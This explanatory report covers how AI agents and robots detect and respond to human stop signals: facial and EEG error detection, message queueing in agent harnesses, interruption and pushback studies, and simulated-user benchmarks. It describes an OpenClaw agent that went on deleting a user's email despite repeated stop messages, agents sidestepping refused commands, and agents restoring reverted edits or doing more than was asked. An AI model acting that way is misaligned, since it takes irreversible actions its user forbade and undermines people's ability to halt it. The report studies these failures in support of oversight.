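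Voice benchmarks handle strangers' speech differently. In Lin and colleagues' tests, an agent should ignore all background speech. That is right for an assistant reading out a recipe but wrong for the robot arm at the gearbox bench. If a colleague across the room shouts "watch out", the arm should stop, even though the colleague isn't its user and may not have been talking to it.

### Detecting errors from faces and voices

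When a machine goes wrong, people often wince, frown or gasp before they decide to do anything about it. ERR@HRI is a series of research competitions in which teams try to detect robot errors from such reactions. *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (2024) introduced the first competition, which used recordings of 23 people talking to a robotic well-being coach. Teams received measurements of the participants' faces, speech and posture, but not the video. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025) covered errors in conversations with robots. Nine teams registered, and the two that submitted models beat the simple model that the organisers provided for comparison.

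*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes the third edition of the challenge, which supplied the raw webcam video. In one dataset, 45 people watched 46 short films of robots and people, 40 of which showed something going wrong. The task was to tell from a viewer's face whether something went wrong in the film they were watching. The organisers tested their baseline, a neural network, on nine people who were not in its training data.

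Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of clip, was 50.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The published scores imply that it reported a failure in 259 of the 283 clips of people watching a failure (92 per cent) and in 39 of the 43 clips of people watching nothing go wrong, a false-alarm rate of 91 per cent. Its ordinary accuracy works out at 81 per cent, lower than the 87 per cent a program would score by answering "failure" every time.

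A report of failure from this network therefore provides almost no information. If a robot estimated a 5 per cent chance that it had made a mistake, the report would raise that to 5.04 per cent. The keypress in the earlier example provided far more information, because a user who wanted a stop was six times as likely to press the key as one who did not.

A second dataset was used to test whether faces give a warning before anything goes wrong. Twenty-nine people watched films that cut off just before the outcome and predicted whether things would end well or badly. The network had to infer each person's prediction from about two seconds of video of their face. Given one clip of a person who expected a bad outcome and one of a person who expected a good one, it would tell which was which about 56 per cent of the time, again compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

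All three teams that submitted valid models beat the baseline in at least one task, so better results than these are possible. The test was also harder in some ways than a real workplace would be. People watching a film at home have nothing at stake and may barely react, while someone standing next to a robot arm has good reason to. The network's only input was a face, but a robot would also have data on what it was doing at the time.

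### Detecting errors from brain signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Shortly after a person makes or notices an error, the recording tends to show a dip, sometimes followed by a rise. Researchers call this pattern an error-related potential.

*Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation* (2017) describes a 2017 experiment in which Salazar-Gomez and others used error-related potentials to correct a robot while it worked. A participant watched the robot choose between two objects. If a classifier detected an error-related potential, the robot changed its choice. After a false alarm, the participant saw the robot abandon the right object, which could set off another error signal. In one condition the system also used these secondary signals, so that it could correct a false alarm.

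When there are only two objects, detecting an error also shows what the robot should do instead. The moment the robot chooses is an obvious one for the classifier to examine. Even so, *The signature of robot action success in EEG signals* (2017) described the accuracy of such studies as having room for improvement and applied deep neural networks to the problem.

A classifier that detects errors better than chance can still make a robot perform worse. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of errors and raises a false alarm after 20 per cent of correct choices, and the robot chooses wrongly 5 times in 100. The classifier will fix 4 of the 5 errors but reverse 19 of the 95 correct choices, leaving the robot with 20 mistakes instead of 5. Secondary signals could correct some of them. The same classifier would help a robot that was wrong half the time, so a method that looks useful in an experiment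 with many deliberate errors can do harm once the robot is competent.

Later studies, including *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials* (2020) and *Continuous ErrP detections during multimodal human-robot interaction* (2022), have tried to detect errors without knowing in advance when one might occur. Continuous detection is closer to real use, but it gives the classifier many more chances to be wrong. A classifier that checks the signal twice a second, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per check, will raise about 72 false alarms an hour.

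In the 2020 study, people with spinal cord injuries used a generic classifier, which spares each user a long training session. Even an unreliable signal may be better than the alternatives for someone who can't push a robot arm away or reach a button.

### Are involuntary reactions worth using?

These reactions are useful mainly because they are fast. Parreira and colleagues point out that robots often depend on users to report a problem, and that the delay can prevent a timely recovery. A wince requires no effort or knowledge of the controls. A bystander who would never think of pressing a button on somebody else's machine might also wince.

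A person can be surprised without disapproving. A worker may jump because a robot arm moved quickly, even though it moved exactly as it should. The ERR@HRI data can't separate surprise from disapproval, because its labels record whether a film showed a failure, or what the viewer expected to happen, and nobody asked the viewers whether they wanted the machine to stop.

Instead of stopping, the robot could slow down for a moment or ask whether something is wrong, which would do little harm if the person was only startled. This works well if the detector has a moderate number of false alarms. With a rate like the baseline's 91 per cent, the robot would be slow nearly all the time, and people would soon tire of its questions.

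People also react differently when a machine fails. Some laugh, and some don't react at all. A system could learn each person's habits, much as it could for the two programmers who used their keyboards differently, but it would have to record how each person looks when things go well and when they go badly, over a long period. This makes the privacy objection more serious.

People can't decide what an involuntary reaction discloses, as they can when they type a message or push a robot's arm. A camera used to detect alarm will also record boredom, tiredness and distress, which might interest an employer more than the robot's mistakes. Visitors and passers-by may not know that the camera is recording them. Parreira and colleagues required the teams to sign an agreement not to pass the videos on, but a company that puts cameras on its own robots has no such agreement with the people it films.

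The usual way to protect privacy is to process the video on the robot and keep only the result. The first two competitions similarly released measurements instead of recordings. This protects people's identities better, though measurements of a face and voice still reveal a good deal about someone's mood. Keeping only measurements may also reduce accuracy, since the organisers switched to raw video partly because the measurements limited the methods that teams could use. Consent is less of a problem with an EEG headset, because people put one on deliberately, but it collects data that the wearer can't see or easily interpret.

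On current evidence, the case for acting on involuntary reactions is strongest for people who have few other ways to signal and have agreed to the monitoring. For everyone else, a detected reaction could be one more reason to slow down when the robot already has grounds for doubt. The robot shouldn't treat a calm face or silence as approval.

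## What happens when a user types while an agent is working

A typed message needs less interpretation than a wince, but it can take much longer to reach the model. Pressing Enter usually only adds the message to the harness's queue, and the model can't change course until the harness next sends it a prompt.

Some harnesses have begun to shorten the wait. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. Since its *v2026.9.2* (2026), users on supported connections have been able to correct OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before it finishes a response. This doesn't help once a command the model requested is running.

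### Hold, insert or abort

The simplest design holds the message until the agent's turn ends. A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, complained about this in *Cursor's queued message doesn't work well with Codex models* (2026). The reply on Cursor's forum was that the editor was working as intended. Holding suits a message such as "when you're done, add a test". In its guide to the Copilot SDK, a toolkit for building GitHub's agent into other programs, GitHub recommends holding most messages because doing so is predictable and doesn't disrupt work in progress.

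A harness can instead steer the agent by inserting the message at the next break between model steps. *Queue steering*, the guide to Amazon's coding agent Kiro, calls this break the "next safe point". In the Copilot SDK, if the turn ends before the harness inserts the message, the harness moves the message to the front of the queue for the next turn.

The third design aborts the turn and, in some products, starts a new one with the user's message.

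Most of the products below steer by default. The Codex entries come from OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, the Claude Code entries from Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, and the OpenClaw entries from OpenClaw's *Command queue*.

| Product | Message sent during a turn | Ways to change this |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot SDK | Waits for the next turn | The developer can set the mode to "immediate", which steers |
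| Copilot's command-line program | Steers | None, as it has no separate queue |
| OpenClaw | Steers | `/queue followup` or `/queue collect` holds messages; `/queue interrupt` makes a new message abort the work |
| Kiro | Steers | Ctrl+S switches to holding; Ctrl+C or Esc cancels the work and sends the waiting message |
| Codex's command-line program | Steers | Tab instead of Enter holds the message |
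| Claude Code | Steers when the running tool calls finish | Ctrl+Enter sends it at once; Esc interrupts the turn |

A message typed while an agent is working can have opposite effects in two GitHub products. Copilot's command-line program treats it as steering. But an app built on GitHub's SDK will, by default, hold the message until the agent has finished, even if the message is "wait".

Keys are just as inconsistent. In Claude Code, Ctrl+Enter is the urgent option. In Replit, according to *Steer or queue follow-up messages*, the same keys reverse the user's steer-or-queue setting for one message. Replit steers by default, so a Claude Code user who presses Ctrl+Enter there in alarm will delay the message until the turn ends. Keys also change meaning within a product. According to a change note preserved in *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of Codex, Enter queued messages during a task until steering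 became the default.

Products also differ in what they do with queued messages after a stop. OpenClaw cancels the queued messages before the work, so that a queued request can't start as the agent is stopping. Claude Code and Kiro send the queued message. This is convenient if the message is a correction, such as "stop that and do this instead". But if it is an extra request from ten minutes earlier, pressing Esc to halt the agent immediately starts it on something else.

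### A "wait" after the second of five deletions

Suppose a model requests five tool calls in one response, each deleting a large folder, and the harness runs them one after another. Each deletion takes 10 seconds. The user notices that they are the wrong folders and sends "wait" at 21 seconds, one second into the third deletion.

In mid-2026, OpenClaw's *Steering queue* described the order of events. The model requests the tool calls, the harness runs the whole batch, and only then does it add any waiting messages and query the model again. The "wait" therefore reaches the model at 50 seconds, after the fifth and last deletion, which is too late to prevent any of them even if the model understands it perfectly.

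OpenClaw has since changed the order. In the current version of its *Steering queue*, the harness checks for messages before starting every call in a sequence after the first. If a message is waiting, the harness skips the remaining calls and tells the model that they did not run.

| Design | "Wait" reaches the model | Folders deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Hold until the turn ends | After the turn, however long that takes | Five, plus any the model goes on to request |
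| Insert after the batch (OpenClaw in mid-2026) | At 50 seconds | Five |
| Insert between calls (OpenClaw now) | At 30 seconds | Three |
| Abort the turn | At 21 seconds, if the harness starts a new turn with it | Two, and part of the third |

In Claude Code, pressing Ctrl+Enter would deliver the "wait" to the model before the running calls finish. But if the deletions are shell commands, Claude Code moves them to the background, where they keep running. The user would have to press Esc to interrupt them.

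The new order in OpenClaw also has gaps. It never skips calls that the model has asked to run in parallel, because the harness launches them all together. In a sequence, it doesn't check for messages before the first call, so that a message can't discard a new plan before any of it has run. If the "wait" had arrived while the model was still writing its request, the first folder would still have been deleted. The harness also can't divide a single call, so if the model had put all five deletions into one shell command, the harness couldn't have inserted a message between them.

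A user who explains the problem loses more time. At 40 words a minute, "hold on, those are the wrong folders" takes about 11 seconds to type. If the user starts typing at 21 seconds, the message goes out at 32, after the fourth deletion has begun.

OpenClaw now shows a "Send now" link below a waiting message when the running tools can safely stop. Clicking it interrupts those tools without ending the turn, and the model then receives the message and a record that the user interrupted the tools. In the example, the third deletion would stop partway through. But the user has to notice the link, and someone watching folders disappear may not look below their own message.

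### Did the message arrive, or did the model misread it?

A missed stop can be a failure of delivery or interpretation, and the two look the same to the user. Delivery fails when the message doesn't reach the model in time to affect the action, and interpretation fails when the model has the message but still acts wrongly, for example by treating "wait" as a comment.

To tell whether delivery failed or the model misread the message, an investigator needs to know when the user pressed Enter, when the message entered the model's prompt, and when the model requested the harmful action. If the model made the request before the message entered its prompt, delivery failed, and a more perceptive model would have done no better. Knowing when the message appeared on the user's screen doesn't help because, according to OpenClaw, neither a visible message nor an acknowledgement shows that the message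 has reached the running agent.

Users can detect some delivery failures by experiment. In *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, a user of OpenAI's Codex app describes sending "go" five times while the agent was working. The user expected steering to insert the messages into the current response, but the app finished the turn and then worked through them one by one. The user found this useful for chaining tasks, but the messages would have taken effect too late for someone relying on steering to prevent a mistake.

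Delivery can also depend on who is typing. Suppose Alice's OpenClaw agent, working in a shared chat, is deleting files, and Bob types "wait". By default, his message joins the turn Alice started. If the administrator has turned this off, the message waits for a separate turn. OpenClaw normally gives no warning of the delay, so Bob may reasonably think he has objected in time.

Some methods that help deliver users' messages also make them harder to interpret. Kiro combines steering messages, so "wait" and "no, carry on" can reach the model as one text. GitHub warns that a rapid series of steering messages can make the agent's work worse, and suggests aborting and starting again for large changes of direction.

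### The agent that went on deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her email. According to the account Willison (2026) reproduces, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that she had tried the same arrangement on a test inbox for weeks.

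This time the agent began deleting messages. A screenshot of the chat in Willison's post shows that Yue asked what was going on at 6:00 pm, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one to trash everything in the inbox older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on the computer.

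The accounts differ on how much she lost. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete her emails. The command in the screenshot would not have deleted recent messages or those on the keep list.

Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens a long conversation to fit in the model's prompt, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. She had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find but, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, thought she might have missed one. Compaction can remove a rule that exists only in the conversation. If the harness had required permission for each deletion, that requirement would still have applied after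 the instruction was lost.

Compaction could explain why the deletions began, but not why three explicit stops failed. The most likely explanation is that OpenClaw didn't recognise her wording as a command. *Slash commands*, part of OpenClaw's documentation at the time, says that a message consisting only of a command skipped the queue and the model. Any other message reached the model only when the harness next passed messages on. The screenshot also shows a command with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. If that loop was a single tool call, no ordinary message could have reached the model until it ended.

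The screenshot can't rule out that the model misinterpreted the messages, because it shows when they appeared in the chat, not when they entered the model's prompt. But an explicit stop shouldn't depend on how or when the model reads it. The harness could have acted on "STOP OPENCLAW" without involving the model.

OpenClaw version 2026.2.24-beta.1, numbered for the day after Yue's post, added "stop openclaw", "please stop" and "do not do that" to the phrases that abort a run (OpenClaw, 2026). It also began to accept punctuation after a phrase, and phrases in other languages. The release notes don't mention Yue, but two of the new phrases are hers. The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, also includes her third message.

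A stop phrase works only if it is the whole message. "Stop" aborts the run, but "stop, those are my tax emails" goes to the model as steering. So does "wait" on its own, which isn't on the list. Strict matching prevents false stops when someone types "stop the server before you update it", but it also fails to stop the run when a frightened user adds a reason. A matching phrase can also stop more than the user meant, since "do not do that" usually objects to one action and OpenClaw now ends the whole run. During a mass deletion, stopping too much is the better mistake because the user can start the agent again.

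Even a recognised stop phrase may not end processes that the agent has started in the background. OpenClaw tells users to ask the agent to kill those. Someone whose agent is deleting email through a background script would therefore have to halt the agent and then tell it to kill the script.

### Typing that nobody has sent

No product in the table documents any response by the agent to an unsent draft. The harness could easily detect such a draft. Claude Code already removes a suggested prompt from the input box when the user starts typing.

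An unsent draft can delay a stop. In minacode, another coding agent, pressing Ctrl-C while the agent is working normally interrupts the task, but if the input box contains a draft, the first press only discards the draft and the agent keeps working. A user who starts typing a complaint and then decides to stop the agent has to press Ctrl-C twice. Claude Code handles this better, because Esc interrupts the turn without sending the draft.

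Pausing the agent whenever the user types would produce many false stops. In the earlier example, users pressed a key at 105 of every 1,000 moments, and at 99 of those they didn't want a stop. If each pause lasted 15 seconds, the agent would lose about 25 minutes to false stops to catch six wanted ones. People would probably also learn not to type while the agent was working, so it would miss useful corrections.

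The harness would waste much less time if it paused only before actions that the user can't undo. Suppose one moment in 50 comes just before such an action, and users are as likely to type then as at other times. There would be about two false pauses per 1,000 moments, or 30 seconds in total. This rule would miss most of the wanted stops, but the ones it caught would be those where a missed stop does the most damage. In the deletion example, the harness would pause before deleting the fourth folder while the user was still typing "hold on, those are the wrong folders", and the user would lose three folders instead of four.

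The harness only needs to detect that someone is typing. Sending the draft to the model would reveal remarks that people reconsider and erase. The pause also needs a time limit, because people sometimes abandon drafts. After a minute without a keypress, the agent could resume work that the user can undo, but it should leave the deletion until someone returns.

### When to steer and when to halt

Steering avoids losing work. Suppose an agent is 18 minutes into a 20-minute test run when the user sends "also check the login page". Aborting would throw away 18 minutes of work even though the user didn't object to anything. Letting the tests finish would waste at most 2 minutes, even if the user did want them to stop. By the earlier formula, the harness should abort only if the probability that the user wants a stop exceeds 18/20, or 0.9.

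Halting prevents further harm without relying on the user to judge how urgent the problem is. With the earlier figures for an irreversible deletion, a 2 per cent chance that the user wants the agent to stop is enough to justify a pause. When a user sends a message during a deletion, the chance is probably well above that, although how often it is depends on what people mean when they interrupt.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different tool calls. Halting would lose work in the call that is already running, but much of the harm it would prevent is in calls that haven't started. When OpenClaw skips the fourth and fifth deletions, the only loss is the few seconds the model takes to request them again if the user did want them. The decision is difficult only for the third deletion, because stopping it midway may leave a folder half deleted.

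A harness could therefore decide which pending calls to run based on their risk. When a user's message arrives, the harness would let harmless calls continue, hold any that the user couldn't undo, and pass the message to the model, which would have to request the held calls again. The same rule would apply to the first call in a sequence and to parallel calls that hadn't yet launched, both of which OpenClaw now runs even if a message has arrived.

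The urgent options in current products depend on how easy the work is to interrupt, not on how much damage it will do if it continues. OpenClaw offers "Send now" if a tool can safely stop, and Claude Code's Ctrl+Enter moves work to the background if it can continue there.

In its default permission mode, Codex edits files and runs commands in the project folder without asking, but asks before it touches anything outside that folder or uses the network. A harness could tighten such a rule while a message is waiting, so that deletions inside the project also need approval until the model has dealt with the message.

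The difficulty is recognising the risky calls. A request to delete a named folder is easy to classify, but a script called `cleanup` could do anything. The harness would have to treat unfamiliar scripts as irreversible while a message is waiting, which would cause some unnecessary pauses.

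## What people mean when they interrupt, refuse or undo an agent's work

Pressing Escape halts Claude Code quickly. The keypress shows that the user wanted the turn to end but not why, and what the agent should do next depends on the reason.

### One key, several reasons

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) sampled 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code. Claude analysed each interruption along with the session around it and grouped similar reasons. The researchers then merged some groups and edited their names. The table gives the five common reasons they list. The responses in the last column are suggestions and not part of the study.

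| Why the user interrupted | Share | What the agent should do next |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | Continue the task with the new information |
| The agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much | 17% | Drop the slow or excessive part and find a shorter way |
| The user had enough help to carry on alone | 7% | Stop, and leave the finished work in place |
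| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or deploying | 7% | Stop, and leave that step to the user |
| The requirements had changed | 5% | Make a new plan before changing anything else |

When a user presses Escape while an agent is repairing a failing login test, what the agent should do next depends on why the user interrupted. If the user is about to explain that the test database has moved, the agent should continue the repair with the new address. If the agent has spent ten minutes running every test in the project, the user probably still wants the repair but wants the agent to run only one test. If the user has already spotted the bug in the agent's first edit, the job is over.

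All of these users want the agent to halt for now, so it should wait after the keypress. Their reasons for interrupting matter when the next message arrives, because the agent then has to decide whether to resume the task. "The database is on port 5433 now" means it should. After a question like "What does this function return?", the agent should probably answer without returning to the login test, because it might redo work the user had taken over.

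Some users interrupt without having a complaint, because they have had enough help or want to do the next step themselves. They account for 14 of the 68 percentage points in the table, or about a fifth. A developer who scored every interruption as a failure would penalize the agent in some cases where it had helped quickly.

These reasons are Claude's inferences from the logs. Nobody asked the users, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the sessions to check. A user who presses Escape and never types again may have been satisfied or may have given up, and the log can look the same in both cases. *SWE-chat* interprets such endings more negatively. Its review of the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings found that one of the most common failures was an interruption that ended the session before the agent had delivered anything useful.

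### Why experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic found that people with about 10 sessions of experience interrupt Claude Code in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 per cent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving each action about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40 per cent, so experienced users don't seem to interrupt more because they trust the agent less.

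Beginners probably have little need to interrupt because they approve actions one at a time and can refuse a bad command before it runs. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and Claude Code's default settings push newcomers towards step-by-step approval whether or not they would have chosen it.

If so, refusals and interruptions are partly substitutes, and neither rate alone measures how often people want an agent to stop. A company that switched all its programmers to automatic approval would probably see more interruptions even if the agent's work did not change.

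### Objections to finished work

The second version of *SWE-chat*, from September 2026, contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories (project folders with a record of past changes). The sessions include 229,000 user messages and 2 million tool calls. The developers all chose to install Entire.io, a tool that logs their sessions and links them to the code they commit, or save, to a repository. About 16 per cent of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository.

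Users interrupted in 4.5 per cent of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for beginners. They objected about ten times as often after a turn had finished, with the researchers classing 45.7 per cent of responses as pushback. Pushback can be a correction ("you changed the wrong file"), a rejection ("undo that") or a failure report ("it's still crashing"). By then there is usually nothing left to stop, and the user wants the agent to fix or remove what it has done.

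The 45.7 per cent is a rough figure. A small language model labelled the messages, and in a test against human labels it correctly judged whether a message was pushback in only 79 cases out of 100. The definition is also broad, so "Actually, let's do X instead" counts as a correction even if the agent did what the user first asked. But the dataset includes only sessions linked to a commit, so it leaves out users who threw away everything the agent wrote and who may have had the strongest objections.

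The wording of the next message can help explain an interruption. In the README session described earlier, the user repeated the original request word for word. A user who had changed their mind would have changed the request, and one who wanted to supply missing context would have added it. Exact repetition suggests that the user thinks the request was clear and the agent strayed from it. The agent should therefore return to the request as written, without searching for a new requirement. The user may instead have thought the first message was lost, but the right response would be the same.

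The timing of an interruption can also indicate what the user objects to. In 14.7 per cent of the interrupted turns in *SWE-chat*, the last tool call was the one Claude Code uses to leave its planning mode and start work, although that call makes up only 0.1 per cent of all tool calls. An interruption at that point is probably an objection to the plan, and the agent has nothing to undo because it hasn't yet changed any code.

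### How often the agent stops to ask

The two studies differ on whether the agent or the user stops work more often. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In *SWE-chat*, Claude Code asks in about 3 per cent of turns, less often than users interrupt it. The researchers call the gap surprising but don't explain it.

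Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counts. Claude Code has a tool for asking the user multiple-choice questions, and *SWE-chat* appears to count only turns that use it. The dataset contains 8,601 calls to this tool, or 3.8 for every 100 user messages, which fits a rate of about 3 per cent if some turns include several calls. A question the agent writes at the end of its reply, such as "Should I update the tests as well?", would not count.

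Claude most often stops to offer a choice between approaches, which accounts for 35 per cent of the stops Anthropic categorises. It also stops to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21 per cent), clarify a vague request (13 per cent), ask for missing passwords or access (12 per cent) and get approval before acting (11 per cent).

The mix of tasks also affects how often agents ask questions. In *SWE-chat*, they did so in 6.8 per cent of turns when the user wanted code written and 2.7 per cent when the user wanted code explained or tested. The two studies therefore don't show that Claude Code became less willing to ask, or that it behaves differently with open-source developers.

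### Refused tool calls

How a refused tool call affects the rest of an agent's plan depends partly on the information the harness passes to the agent. In Anthropic's guide for developers building applications on Claude's agent software, a refusal blocks the call and returns a message to the model. "Claude sees this message and may adjust its approach." The guide advises developers to include the reason for the refusal in the message. It also lists separate options for suggesting an alternative, redirecting the agent entirely and approving a call with changes.

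An application that offers only "yes" and "no" loses these distinctions. A user who refuses `npm install`, a command that downloads the packages a JavaScript project needs, may prefer a different download tool or may not want any new packages. After a bare "no", the model might try another command with the same effect, which would be fine if the user only disliked the tool but not if they wanted no new packages.

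When a user refuses a command without giving a reason, the safer assumption is that the refusal covers the effect as well as the command. If a user won't let an agent delete a folder with a shell command, the agent shouldn't delete it with a Python script instead, because users can't reliably stop an agent that works around their refusals. The agent can ask one question to find out whether the user objected to the method or the deletion.

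A refusal can come from a rule instead of a person. In Anthropic's software, rules set up in advance can deny a tool call before the user sees it. The message to the model should make clear which kind of refusal it was, because a rule is evidence of a standing policy, while a person's refusal is evidence of what that person wants now.

People can also refuse by accident. In the guide's sample program, any reply except "y" counts as a refusal, so a user who types "ok" blocks the action. This is a sensible default because the user only has to reply again to correct the mistake. Silence never counts as approval, since the agent can wait indefinitely for an answer.

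### What happens to the agent's code

Many objections never appear in the conversation because the user simply changes the files. *SWE-chat* measured this by replaying each of the agent's edits and comparing the result with the code that the user committed. It could clearly match lines to sessions in 47.7 per cent of sessions, and it excluded those in which people wrote all the committed code.

| What happened to the agent's lines | All these sessions | User and agent both wrote code | Agent wrote over 99% of the code |
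|---|---|---|---|
| Survived into the commit | 59.4% | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| The agent overwrote them | 8.1% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| The user overwrote them | 2.7% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| The user deleted them or left them out | 29.8% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

The shares of lines that users overwrote are the remainder after subtracting the other three shares. People seldom rewrite the agent's lines and are about eleven times as likely to delete them. In a manual check of 100 deletions, the deleted code did not reappear in the commit in any form in 92 cases. The lines that the agent overwrote partly reflect users' objections, since the agent typically rewrites its own code after the user objects in the conversation.

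Leaving an agent's code out of a commit is weaker evidence of disapproval than saying "undo that". The user may have deleted a test script that was no longer needed, or saved a good change for a later commit. Committing the code doesn't prove approval either. Users keep more of the agent's code when it writes nearly everything, but they may be checking it less carefully.

Chat logs alone give a different impression. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 16,118 disagreements between developers and agents in 20,574 recorded sessions, including 5,785 from *SWE-chat*. Only 9.3 per cent of the disagreements had a visible resolution. In 91.5 per cent of the resolved cases, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in another 5.5 per cent, the developer mentioned reverting, patching or finishing the work themselves.

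Such takeovers were most common after the agent had done more than the developer asked, at 13.3 per cent. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking an undo button is easier than describing what to roll back. Overreach is therefore a plausible first guess at the reason when a user reverts an edit that the request didn't call for. But they could count only developers who mentioned taking over, so the figures leave out those who undid the work without saying so.

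### How an agent restores what the user removed

When a user changes a file while an agent is working, the model's prompt may still contain the old version, even if the harness adds a note about the change, as Claude Code does. *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's guide to one of its earlier coding models, includes a recommended prompt with a rule for such changes: "NEVER revert existing changes you did not make unless explicitly requested".

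Under the prompt, the agent should work with the user's changes if they are in files it recently edited and ignore them if they are in unrelated files. If it notices unexpected changes while it is working, it should stop immediately and ask the user how to proceed. A revert of the agent's latest edit fits both the instruction to work with the change and the instruction to stop, so the agent has to choose between them.

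Agents can also break the rule without noticing. An agent might rewrite a whole file from the version in its prompt and restore a function the user deleted. It might see a test fail because the function is missing and write the function again. Or it might find an item in its plan that seems unfinished and redo it.

OpenAI's prompt requires the agent to mark every item in its plan as done, blocked or cancelled before it finishes. A user's revert may well mean that an item is cancelled, but the files look the same as if the agent had never started it. The prompt also includes instructions to persist "unless the user explicitly pauses or redirects you" and not to end a turn with questions unless truly blocked. A silent revert isn't an explicit pause or redirection, and it usually doesn't block the agent. An agent that follows these instructions closely may therefore restore the edit if it doesn't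 recognise the revert as an unexpected change.

Tang and colleagues found related mistakes among the 4.3 per cent of disagreements they attribute to lost context. In these cases, the agent failed to carry an earlier decision forward, for example by going back to a previous user interface design or deleting something the developer had asked it to keep.

A harness could catch some of these mistakes without relying on the model. It has a record of the lines the agent wrote and can detect when somebody else removes them. If a later tool call would put the same lines back, the harness could hold the call and prompt the user to confirm it. This check would miss the same function if the agent rewrote it with different code. It would also stop the agent wrongly when the user had asked for the lines back, unless the harness took that request into account.

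### One reverted file and no message

Suppose a user asks an agent to add a time limit to a program's web requests. The agent edits the request code in `client.py`, stores the limit in `settings.py`, and tests it in `test_client.py`. The user then reverts `settings.py` and says nothing.

| What the revert could mean | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The limit belongs somewhere else, but the other edits are fine | The user commits the other two files or continues to work on them |
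| The agent should leave the settings file alone | A project rule protects the file, or the user has reverted changes to it before |
| The whole approach is wrong | The user reverts the other two files soon afterwards |
| The user wants to write this part | The user starts editing the same lines |
| The user is checking what the edit did | The user runs the program with and without it |
| The user reverted the wrong file | The user brings the edit back and reverts a different one |
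| Nobody chose to revert it | The time matches a switch to another version of the project, or a tool call by another agent |

Under most of these meanings, the agent should not reapply its edit. If the user is running a comparison, reapplying the edit would spoil it. If the user reverted the file by mistake, the agent loses little by asking first. The agent can therefore leave `settings.py` alone even before it knows what the user meant.

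Whether to keep working on the other two files is less clear, but what the user does next can help the agent decide. Suppose the agent starts with a 50 per cent probability that the user objects only to the change in `settings.py`, 20 per cent that the whole approach is wrong, 20 per cent that the user is running a comparison and 10 per cent that nobody chose to revert the file. For two minutes, the user is active in the editor but leaves the other files alone. If the probability of this behaviour under the four explanations is 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 respectively, Bayes' rule changes the estimates to 66, 3, 18 and 13 per cent. If the user has gone to lunch, two minutes of inactivity are equally likely under every explanation, so the estimates don't change.

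`client.py` still tries to read a limit that no longer exists, so the tests fail. The agent should explain the conflict and ask whether to keep the limit in `client.py` or remove it altogether, even though restoring the edit would be the quickest way to make the tests pass. The agent can't tell from one silent revert whether it should also avoid `settings.py` in future tasks.

### Pushback from simulated users

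Developers can't test a new agent just by replaying old complaints, because it may not make the mistake that the original user complained about. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions into tests in which a language model plays the user. The model's instructions describe what the real user wanted and what prompted each of their messages. After each of the agent's turns, the simulated user can stay silent, ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or ask it to inspect something external.

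The researchers score an agent on its final code and on how much correction it needed, counting each explicit correction as 1 and each milder nudge as 0.2. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the seven models they tested, passed 63 per cent of its runs with an average correction score of 1.38. MiniMax-2.7, the weakest, passed 40 per cent with a score of 2.17. Models that passed more runs tended to need less correction (a correlation of −0.92). The simulated users' writing was also fairly convincing. When four people compared real and simulated conversations, they mistook the simulated one for the real one in 46 per cent of their judgements, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

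Wu and colleagues' simulated user can object to finished work but cannot interrupt during a turn or edit files, so an agent that restores every edit a user reverts could still get a perfect score. The researchers also excluded sessions in which the human had written most of the final change, which probably removed many of the users who had given up on the agent and taken over.

A simulated user that can only follow a script may also fail to object when a real person would. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) instead model what the real user wanted, what would satisfy them and what prompted each request. If the real user complained that an agent had committed code too early, the simulated user complains only if the new agent also commits code too early.

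To test this, they replayed 89 sessions with two versions of an agent. They instructed one to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to, and the other to avoid them. A realistic simulated user should give the second agent an easier time. They scored each replay as

score = s · (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1)

where s is the share of the user's goals that the agent met, and n_real and n_sim are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. If the real user sent 5 messages and the agent met 80 per cent of the goals, it scores 1.2 when the simulated user needs only 3 messages, and 0.48 when the simulated user needs 9. The formula counts a correction and a welcome new request as the same burden.

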